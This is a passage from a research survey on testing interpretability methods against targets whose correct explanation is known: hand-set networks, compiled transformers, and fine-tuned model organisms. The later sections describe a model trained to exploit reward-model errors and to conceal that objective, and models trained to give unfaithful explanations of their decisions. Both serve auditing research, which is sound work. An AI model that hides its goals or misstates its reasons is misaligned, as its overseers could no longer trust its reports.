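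Models newer than GPT-4 have tackled similar problems with mixed results. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini had perfect scores on three of 11 easy hidden rules and one of nine hard ones in one type of task. None of its other scores on the hard rules was above 0.13. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) had models work out what software does by calling it. Hallucination caused only 0.7% of the failures of the three strongest models, which included Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash. But these models tested standard inputs more often than edge cases and rarely tried anything that could refute their current hypothesis, so their descriptions missed major parts of the software's behaviour.

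The strongest result comes from *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), in which agents run experiments in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In the benchmark's frontier tier, a reference solver succeeded in 79 of 84 episodes, a model labelled Sol in 71, and two weaker models in 32 and 7. The two weaker models generally ran similar numbers of experiments, so the gap between them probably comes from which experiments they chose and what they concluded from the results.

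### Networks with weights set by hand

FIND's agents work only from inputs and outputs. Testing a method that uses gradients or activations requires a network. Training one on simple data is not enough, because the network may ignore features that are relevant to the label. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues placed objects in the centre and at the edge of each image and made both relevant to the label, but a trained network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

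They therefore chose the weights themselves. Their main network looks at patches of several colours on a plain background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, enough to resemble an ordinary image classifier in size, and it consists of standard parts. One of these is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. For whole numbers, the expression

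ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting "greater than 5" from "greater than 4" gives a detector for exactly 5. A colour on a screen is three such numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network adds three detectors, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour.

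Every pixel in a patch affects the count equally, and the background does not affect it. A correct attribution therefore marks all the patches, with pixels of the winning colour counting in favour and pixels of other colours counting against. Zhang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1, combining the share of its attribution that fell on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it found. They counted any score below 0.5 as a failure.

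Several failures depended on a setting. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference image, a common default, but passed when the reference matched the true background, a very dark grey. Against black, every background pixel differs slightly and can receive part of the score. LIME, which treats groups of neighbouring pixels as single features, failed with one algorithm for forming the groups and passed with two others. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that counted in favour with those that counted against. On a photograph, a tester would see that the heat maps changed with the settings but couldn't tell which were correct.

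The same network can test the measures that researchers use when they don't know the correct explanation. Many of these measures add or remove the pixels that a method ranks highest and record how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of the network that behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do on unfamiliar inputs. They then correlated each measure's ranking of the explanation methods with the true ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation fell from 0.42 with the predictable network to 0.02 with the unpredictable one for a measure that adds pixels step by step, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for one that removes them.

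### Unit tests and a fault in a library

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, to feature attributions. It uses small networks that each show one kind of behaviour. The simplest computes a weighted sum, and all seven methods tested were almost exactly right on it. In another, a feature matters when its value is zero, as when a heart rate of zero determines a diagnosis. A method that multiplies each input by its slope gives that feature a score of zero, and it had by far the largest error on this test.

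A third network chooses between classes, and some of its features add the same amount to every class's score. The last step turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores, so these features cannot change the result and should receive no weight. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the scores before the last step and then normalising the attributions, but Captum normalised them only when explaining the probabilities. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

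On a trained network for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002. A tester who started with trained networks would probably have missed the fault, and would certainly have struggled to locate it.

Knowing the mechanism does not always settle what the scores should be. Suppose a hand-set loan network approves applicants only if they have both a sufficient income and a clean credit history. Removing either one turns an approval into a rejection, so an answer key based on removal gives each feature a score of 1. Shapley values divide the approval between them and give each 0.5. Both sets of scores describe the network accurately. Lee and colleagues derive their key by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. This convention is reasonable, but it favours methods that also use it.

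### Answer keys made by removing parts

The choice of convention also affects a larger comparison, in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods on images, time series and tables. Their targets are only partly hand-written, because they designed the data but trained a model on it. They then computed the answer key by removing one part of the input at a time and recording the change in the model's output, so the key describes the trained model even where the model makes mistakes.

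For images, they used silhouettes of artificial birds made of six parts, such as beak, wings and tail. The training data included birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings was a familiar kind of input. They turned the same birds into time series of up to 1,251 steps by tracing each outline and recording its distance from a central point. The tables had three numeric features and a label that depended on a weighted sum of their sines. The results below give the average overlap between each method's scores and the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match.

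| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP (SHAP for time series), two variants | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |
| LORE (based on decision rules) | – | – | 0.78 |

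No method did well on all the data it could handle. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed on time series because it treated each time step as a separate feature, although neighbouring steps are related.

The near-perfect result for the gradient is weaker evidence than it seems. In the tables, "removing" a feature means lowering it by one hundredth of its range. Over such a small step, the change in output is almost exactly proportional to the slope, so a method that reports the slope is almost certain to score well. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compared the input with all zeros, a much larger change, and may have correctly explained the effect of that change.

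Even with a fixed key, the ranking of methods depends on how the tester compares scores. LIME had the lowest overlap on images, but it came first on a second measure, which checks whether a method gives relevant pixels higher scores than randomly chosen ones. LIME scored 0.93 on this measure, while integrated gradients scored 0.51, about chance. LIME's segments separated the bird from the background well but did not show which parts of the bird mattered most.

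### Programs compiled into transformers

Testing a feature attribution method requires ground truth only for the inputs, but testing a method that looks for circuits requires it for every internal step. Setting the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind language models) by hand would take too long, so *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this by compiling programs into weights. The tester writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

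One of their programs computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx" it runs as follows:

1. It marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, it selects all positions up to that one and averages their marks, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Step 1 treats each letter separately, so Tracr turns it into an MLP layer, which processes each position on its own. Step 2 combines several positions, so Tracr turns it into an attention head. The compiler works out which values each variable can take and puts the operations into layers in the right order. It also reserves separate dimensions for each variable in the residual stream, the list of numbers that all layers read from and add to. The stream in this network has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one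 holds the fraction.

Compiled networks can separate methods that find the mechanism from those that only predict the output. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks the pair in a single step, while the other checks "the previous letter is a" and "this letter is b" separately and combines the results. The compiled networks give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of up to four letters, so no agent limited to inputs and outputs could tell them apart on these strings. A method meant to describe the mechanism should be able to distinguish them.

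Language models can now do part of this work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could explain what each component does in 84 circuits derived from RASP programs. The networks came from *InterpBench* (2024), which retrains Tracr's networks so that their weights look more natural. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned 79% of components to the right one of five roles, compared with 44% for always naming the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the overall task in 83% of cases, but the agents also received examples of inputs and outputs, so they may have inferred some tasks mostly from those examples rather than from the circuit.

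Free-form descriptions of the components were weaker, with a best average of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with a sensible hypothesis but failed while testing it because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run. Khan and colleagues left out a well-known language-model circuit because the agents might have remembered published accounts of it. Newly written programs largely avoid this problem.

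### How written weights differ from learned ones

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often represent many variables in shared ones. SAEs are mainly meant to separate variables that share dimensions, so testing one on an uncompressed Tracr network would leave most of its function untested. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers use.

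Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream while freezing all other weights. The "x" network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. It appeared to store each number's destination as a single value, while the compiled version used a separate dimension for every possible destination. Even this limited training changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described it exactly. The researchers describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

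A method can also succeed by exploiting the regularity of compiled weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover RASP programs from the weights of transformers compiled with Tracr. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs behaved like the originals. The researchers note that the weights have a simple form, and a decompiler that has learned one compiler's patterns may be useless on a trained transformer.

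Hand-set weights can also make a target harder to explain than a trained one. In one of the networks built by Lee and colleagues, certain features cancel the effect of others. This sets a hidden neuron to zero, where its slope is also zero, so methods based on slopes assign no importance to either feature. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on this network and 0.060 on a network trained for the same task. The researchers suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so some slopes survive. Sampled Shapley values, which do not use slopes, had similar errors on the two networks, 0.055 and 0.068. The comparison suggests that much of the error of integrated gradients came from the hand-set weights rather than the task.

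Some learned mechanisms may resemble programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts from transformers trained in the ordinary way, removes connections that do not affect the output, and translates the rest into short programs. The translation needed a new dialect of RASP because the original language either selects or ignores each position, while attention in a trained transformer gives every position some weight.

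## Networks trained on controlled data or trained to follow a known circuit

A trained target network has weights like those of a real model, but testers can no longer look up its mechanism in a program. They still know the rule that generated the data and, in some experiments, the circuit that training was supposed to produce. They have to check whether the network follows that rule or circuit before using it to judge an explanation.

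### Blaming the method for the model's error

A method that describes the network correctly can score badly against an answer key taken from the data, as with the loan model that relied on the postcode instead of income. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, gives an example from a published benchmark. The benchmark's data consist of clusters of points, and its answer key lists the features that matter in each cluster. The key omits horizontal position for one cluster, but a network trained on the data used it to separate that cluster from its neighbour, so a method that reported this correctly would lose marks.

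Researchers usually defend the assumption that a network uses the intended features by pointing to its high accuracy. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, the backgrounds for all six shapes come from the same collection and give no clue to the shape, so the networks, which named about 99% of the test shapes correctly, can hardly have relied on the background. But they may have relied on only part of a shape, such as one corner of a triangle. A method that correctly marked only that corner would then score poorly against the key. Accuracy also doesn't show which feature a network uses when two features both predict the label, since it may use only one of them, as Zhang and colleagues found.

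Akhavan Rahnama prefers targets that people can read, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Each feature contributes its weight times its value. If the weight is 0.5 for every 10,000 of income, an income of 40,000 contributes 2, and a method that reports a different contribution is wrong. Akhavan Rahnama concedes that success on such simple models does not show that a method can explain a network.

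The tester can also keep the network and either change one feature at a time to check that the output responds as the rule predicts, or train the network's internal steps to follow a chosen circuit.

### From single objects to conditional rules

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) checked their networks feature by feature and then made the task harder in steps. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64-by-64-pixel images with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of the three can be missing, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers chose a rule, labelled the images by it and trained a network on them.

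They used seven rules. Two are simple, because only one object matters: "1 if the large box is present" and "0 for an A, 1 for a B". The other five involve several objects. One of these returns 1 only if both boxes are present. The remaining four are conditional, for example:

- If the large box is present, return 1 if the small box is there too and 0 if it is not.
- If the large box is missing, return 0 for an A and 1 for a B.

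A bank would have a rule like this if it looked at the guarantor's income when there was a guarantor and at the applicant's income otherwise.

To check that a network had learned its rule, the researchers measured its accuracy on new images separately for each combination. Overall accuracy could have hidden a rare combination that the network got wrong. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% for every combination, and mostly 100%. Many combinations differ by a single object, so these results show, for instance, that adding a letter almost never changes the answer of a network trained on the boxes.

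The check has a gap for the letter rule. Images without a letter have no label under this rule, so the researchers left them out. A network could therefore detect only B and output 0 whenever B is absent. An A would then affect its output no more than the black background does, yet methods must highlight the A to match the key.

Kim and colleagues scored each heat map by the share of its attribution that fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than 0.5 as a success. The more common measure keeps only the highest-scoring pixels and calculates their overlap with the relevant object. In one example from the paper, a heat map gives every pixel of the relevant object a score of 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8. The overlap is perfect, although 24% of the attribution is on the irrelevant object.

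With simple rules, most methods passed on average, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but the plain gradient and three related methods did not. Even with these rules, adding irrelevant objects to an image drew attribution away from the relevant object, although the network's rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

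With complex rules, the average fell for every method. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time) barely reached 0.5. The average dropped more for DeepSHAP and for Grad-CAM, which builds its heat map from a late layer. Only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination for a complex rule, and it did so only for the two-box rule.

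Under the conditional rule above, if an image contains the large box and a B but no small box, the network returns 0 because of the boxes, and the letter is irrelevant. Of 15 methods and variants, 13 had their lowest score on this combination, and most of those 13 gave the letter more weight than the box. In the loan version, they would highlight the applicant's salary when the guarantor's income decided the outcome. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not tell from its heat maps which rule a network followed.

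In the last step, Kim and colleagues kept the objects and rules but replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The methods' scores on their worst combinations were lower than with black backgrounds, and were again lower for complex rules than for simple ones. Even for simple rules, all methods now scored far below 0.5 on their worst combination.

The researchers suggest that a method's score on SMERF is roughly an optimistic upper bound on its performance in more realistic settings. In support of this, scores dropped from simple to complex rules, and the researchers found the same drop with two larger network designs. But difficulty does not always rise with realism. Integrated gradients did worse on one of Lee and colleagues' hand-set networks than on a trained network for the same task. The stadium photographs changed only the background, so they provide little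 evidence about objects that are themselves natural.

### Features that only cancel noise

In SMERF, an irrelevant object doesn't affect the label and, as far as the checks can show, doesn't affect the network either. But some features, which statisticians call suppressor variables, have no relation to the label and still belong in the best possible model.

Suppose that default depends only on an applicant's regular income r, and that applicants also receive one-off payments e, such as tax refunds, whose size has nothing to do with r. The bank's records contain two features:

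x₁ = r + e (total monthly deposits)

x₂ = e (one-off payments)

On its own, x₂ says nothing about default. But x₁ is a noisy measure of regular income, and subtracting x₂ removes the noise exactly. The best linear score is therefore

f = x₁ − x₂ = r,

in which the useless-looking feature has as much weight as the useful one.

An average applicant has deposits of 2,200, including 200 in one-off payments, and another has 3,000, including 1,000 in one-off payments. Both have a regular income of 2,000 and get the same score. Interventional Shapley values explain the second applicant's score as +800 for the deposits and −800 for the one-off payments. A loan officer might conclude that people who receive large refunds are bad borrowers, although they default no more often than anyone else. The observational version also gives x₂ a nonzero attribution, because learning its value once the total deposits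 are known changes the prediction.

The value −800 correctly describes the model, because the score falls if x₂ rises and x₁ stays the same, but it is misleading about what predicts default. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, define importance by what predicts the label, so they count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label or the designers built one in. Their benchmark measures agreement with data ground truth, so a method can do badly on it because it is faithful to the model.

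The images are again 64 by 64 pixels. Each contains one or both of two shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- **Linear.** A T near one corner or an L near the opposite corner is added to the background.
- **Multiplicative.** The same shapes change the background by multiplication.
- **Moving.** The shapes appear anywhere in the image and in any of four rotations.
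- **XOR.** Both shapes appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing creates the suppressors because it gives neighbouring pixels similar noise. A network can then use a pixel just outside the shape to estimate the noise inside it and subtract that estimate, as the loan model does with one-off payments.

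The researchers trained three kinds of model and tested 16 explanation methods on images that all suitable models had classified correctly. They also scored four "explanations" that ignore the model: random numbers, the image itself and two edge-detection filters, which mark places where the brightness changes abruptly. These are negative controls, because their scores require no information about the model.

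Popular methods were often not significantly better than random numbers or edge detection. With smoothed backgrounds, one edge filter beat nearly all the methods on the moving and XOR tasks. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as one would expect if they gave weight to suppressors. No method was always best, and explanations could differ greatly between two models with similar accuracy.

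The edge filter does well partly because of how the test was designed. Clark and colleagues had to make the shapes in the moving task stand out strongly for the networks to learn it, which also makes their outlines easier to detect. Because a network may use only some of a shape's pixels, they chose measures that penalise missing pixels less than wrongly highlighted ones. They required an accuracy of only 80%, lower than in SMERF, so a method is more likely to be blamed for what the model did. Even so, if a heat map scores no better than an edge filter, users have no reason to think it contains information about the model.

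*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a later method that tries to remove the suppressors. The method starts from a simple local model, such as the one LIME fits, and converts its weights into a description of how the features vary with the prediction. In the loan example, one-off payments do not vary with f, which equals regular income, so they would receive a score of zero. After extensive tuning of the methods' settings on XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal consistently beat the others and gave less weight to irrelevant pixels. It suits a bank that wants to know what predicts default, but an applicant whose score fell because the bank recorded a refund that never arrived would learn more from the −800.

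### Removing parts instead of pixels

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth remove whole body parts from computer-generated birds to avoid the artefacts that blanked-out pixels can cause. Each of the 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. As with the artificial birds of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, some birds in the training images lack parts, and their labels list every species they could still belong to.

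The researchers compared the importance a method gave each part with the drop in the network's output when they removed that part. In one further test, they used the rule that defined the species as the answer key and excluded every image the network had misclassified.

The study covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Most methods were fairly good at finding the important parts and much worse at ranking them by importance. LIME, for example, was about as good as integrated gradients at identifying relevant parts but could not give them meaningful scores. The ranking of methods also changed from one network to another, so a tester who used only one network might have chosen a different method as the best.

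Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time is limited because it treats each part as if it contributed separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one of them changes nothing, so the key gives both a score of zero.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Controlled data do not determine which circuit a network learns, so *InterpBench* also trains the network's internal steps. It takes a circuit from a program compiled with Tracr and trains a new transformer to respond to interventions as that circuit would.

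In an interchange intervention, the tester runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces the activations of one component with those it had on another input, the source. For example, a program might compute 3x + 2 in two steps, first a = 3x and then a + 2. It returns 5 for the base x = 1. If the source is x = 4, the tester replaces the base value a = 3 with the source value a = 12, and the program returns 14.

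An earlier procedure, interchange intervention training, uses this to shape a network:

1. The tester assigns each step of the program to a component of the network.
2. The tester picks a base, a source and a step, makes the swap in the program and notes the result, here 14.
3. The tester makes the same swap in the assigned component and adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to 14.

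After many repetitions, the assigned components respond to swaps as the program's steps do. But the procedure never swaps the other components. Suppose the network has three components, A, B and C, and only A has an assigned step. A returns 3x, B returns x, C returns −x, and the network adds them up and then adds 2. For x = 1 the result is 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5. Replacing A's value with its value for x = 4 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14. Both results are correct, and the network passes every test, yet making the same swap in B alone changes the output from 5 to 8. An explanation method that included B in the circuit would describe the network correctly but be marked wrong under the answer key.

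Strict interchange intervention training closes this gap by also swapping components outside the circuit. It penalises the network for three kinds of error:

- an output that differs from the program's after a swap inside the circuit
- an output that changes after a swap outside the circuit
- a wrong answer when nobody has swapped anything

The 16 main networks were trained until they passed every swap on a separate set of inputs. The latest version of the benchmark has 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr circuits. The other completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, using a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2 small. The weights of the strictly trained networks are distributed much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's weights are.

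How well the circuits appear to capture the networks' mechanisms depends partly on the test. When the researchers replaced the activations of a component outside the circuit with its activations from other inputs, or with its average activation, the output changed in at most 9% of cases. Setting activations to zero had large effects for some components outside the circuit. In one network, zeroing the median such component changed the output 75% of the time. One explanation is that strict training penalises only contributions that vary with the input. For example, if a component always adds 2, replacing its activations with those from other inputs changes nothing, but setting them to zero removes the 2. The paper acknowledges that its circuits may not be entirely correct, but also notes that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

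Training a network to follow a known circuit can also fail outright. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to extend the benchmark with 30 more programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. Discarding the failures is right, since their answer keys would be wrong, but the benchmark then contains only mechanisms that this kind of training can produce, and a method's score may not carry over to others.

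### How well methods recover an imposed circuit

When a network's circuit is known, a tester can count how many of the circuit's connections a method finds. *InterpBench* compares five methods on its 16 main networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, cutting connections one at a time and leaving out those whose removal makes little difference. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A refined version averages the gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. The other two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, one for components and one for connections. Both train a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour.

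The score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above one outside it. ACDC and the refined version of edge attribution patching did best, with no significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing on connections was close behind, and plain edge attribution patching did poorly. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, found no clear difference between the two. Hand-found circuits are a doubtful ground truth, because in GPT-2 small some components outside the published name-completion circuit affect the output more than some inside it.

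The training may have biased the comparison. The researchers found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them until every swap succeeded. Small gradients handicap methods that depend on them, so the plain version of edge attribution patching might do better on an ordinary network. If so, the objection that a target is unnatural would apply here. A tester could check by stopping the training earlier and repeating the comparison.

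Because the true circuit is known, later work counts false connections and missed connections separately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which made the same total number of errors as refined edge attribution patching on 11 of the 16 networks and differed by at most one on the rest. CircuitLasso added fewer false connections (0.44 per network, compared with 0.54) but missed more true ones (1.90, compared with 1.65). A bank looking for any use of a forbidden feature would probably care more about the missed connections. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, includes a strictly trained network so that it can count both kinds of error.

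Strict training can also produce networks that solve the same task in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks of two to six layers to follow each of several programs for one task. A method that describes mechanisms should then identify the same program in two networks of different sizes, and distinguish two networks that give the same answers using different programs.

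### Using known circuits to check the score

On real models, researchers usually judge a circuit by running it with the rest of the network replaced and comparing its output with the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench networks to test whether a better score means a better circuit. They made many altered circuits of the same size by swapping out between one component and 75% of the components in each known circuit. They measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new inputs when everything outside the circuit was replaced with activations from other inputs. The known circuits matched the full model in 97% to 100% of cases.

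The score was not always higher for the circuit that matched the model's answers more often. When the researchers calculated it in the ordinary way, also with activations from other inputs, it ranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits in the wrong order, depending on the network. When they used zeros instead of those activations, the figure reached 70% on two networks. On one of these, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The known circuit almost always agreed with the model, so the higher-scoring circuit must nearly always have been the altered one.

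Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replacement itself. The remaining components receive inputs that they never get in the intact model, and a circuit can score well because it handles these inputs well. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking became correct in 96. The very large errors with zeros may be partly due to strict training, which did not prepare the networks for zeros. This does not explain the errors with ordinary replacements, which the researchers also found in language models trained in the usual way. They counted a circuit as better if it agreed more with the model's answers, not if it had more correct connections, so the study shows that the score can be wrong about behaviour but does not establish how often it is wrong about the mechanism.

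The networks in InterpBench are tiny and each performs a single task, so results on them may not hold for large language models. Khan and colleagues took a first step towards such models by giving their agents a circuit for adding three numbers, which other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly correctly. These results are encouraging, but nobody built this circuit, so "correct" means consistent with what human researchers had concluded about it.

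## Language models with planted rules and behaviours

Testers who want a full language model with a known correct explanation usually fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on examples of one chosen rule or behaviour. The resulting model, called a model organism, still has billions of weights and most of the original's general knowledge.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a language model used for loan decisions so that it rejects applicants from the north and denies doing so. The tester knows the planted behaviour but not how the network produces it. The network might have a single step that recognises northern postcodes, or it might respond separately to dozens of town names. An auditor who reports "rejects applicants from the north" is right in either case. This stage can therefore show whether a method helps someone find or predict a behaviour, but not whether it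 correctly describes the network's internal steps. Testers can check such a description on a program compiled with Tracr, because they know its internal steps.

### A blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also exploited errors outside those 47. The ways of exploiting the 52 errors have only their supposed effect on reward models in common, so the researchers concluded that Claude had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They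 also trained it never to reveal this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three found the objective and the list of errors. The fourth failed, and was the only team without access to the training data. One researcher on the most successful team needed 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the SAE features (learned directions) that became active, and found one that led to the documents about reward models.

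Anthropic then tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence as the query, it found the crucial documents as well as the SAE had. The SAE did better when the query was an omelette recipe containing chocolate. The search returned only more recipes, whereas the SAE features active during the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, especially as a real model's training data may contain no small set of documents that explains the whole problem.

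### When the model gives the answer away

A black-box baseline is fair only if the auditor can also ask the model for its reasons. Otherwise, an apparent gain from looking inside the model may come from information that its answers would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. If asking the loan model reveals that it rejected someone for living in the north, an SAE that points to the same reason adds no information.

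They prove a limit on what internal access can add. Let D be the decisions that the auditor has already seen, V the model's own explanation, W the output of an internal tool, and Y the model's decision on a new input X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the evidence in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which seeing W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the model's explanation already determines every decision, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions.

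The lower limit holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the upper limit, suppose the existing evidence gives "approve" a probability p. The best predictor picks the more probable answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The tool changes p, and the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities then limit the average change to the square root in the formula.

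A tool can provide information without improving accuracy. If p is 0.8 and the tool moves it to 0.9 or 0.7 equally often, always predicting "approve" is still best and is right in 80% of cases. The tool supplies about 0.032 nats of information, for which the formula allows a gain of up to 13 percentage points. The bound also assumes an ideal predictor. A real auditor who has misread the ten decisions may benefit from a tool that only repeats the information in those decisions.

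### Pando's car buyers

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to control what the model's answers reveal. A third of the copies decide whether to buy a car, a third whether to watch a film, and a third whether a request breaks a safety policy.

Each car has ten fields. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition have two possible values each, while year, horsepower, miles per gallon, number of seats and price are numbers. A randomly drawn decision tree determines the answer. A tree of depth 1 tests one field, such as whether the car is used. A tree of depth 4 tests four fields in turn, and the order of the tests and the thresholds can differ between branches. The researchers trained each copy on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings, and kept it only if it was more than 95% accurate on new cases.

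They drew 20 trees for every combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation. The three types were:

- **No explanation.** The model learned to answer only "yes" or "no".
- **Faithful.** It also learned to give the real reason, such as "yes, because the condition is used".
- **Unfaithful.** It learned to give a reason from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. A model that decides by condition might cite the brand.

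An auditing agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, sees the fine-tuned model's decisions on ten random cars and, in most versions, one tool's output on the same cars. It writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 uses this rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cars. The score is the share of correct predictions. Every version gets the same cars and instructions, so differences in score come from the tool's output and how well GPT-5.1 uses it.

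Agents that received the model's own explanation got it by prefilling, which means starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. The gradient tool measures how strongly each word affects the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", then adds up these effects within each field. Relevance patching does much the same, but modifies the gradient calculation with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens treats activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the last layer and converts them into words. Circuit tracing produces a graph of features that lead from the input to the answer.

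The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column, field F1, measures only whether the agent named the right fields. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named fields that are in the rule) and recall (the share of the rule's fields that the agent named). If the rule uses condition, price and year and the agent names condition, price and colour, then precision, recall and F1 are all two-thirds.

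| Information added to the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, faithful | Accuracy, unfaithful | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (black-box baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE features with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
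| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

The middle column shows the confounder's effect. When models explain themselves faithfully, asking them works better than relevance patching. Relevance patching still beats the baseline by 6.4 points, so a tester who compared it only with the baseline would recommend it. When the explanations are unfaithful, asking is worse than using the ten decisions alone, and the agents that asked named fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance.

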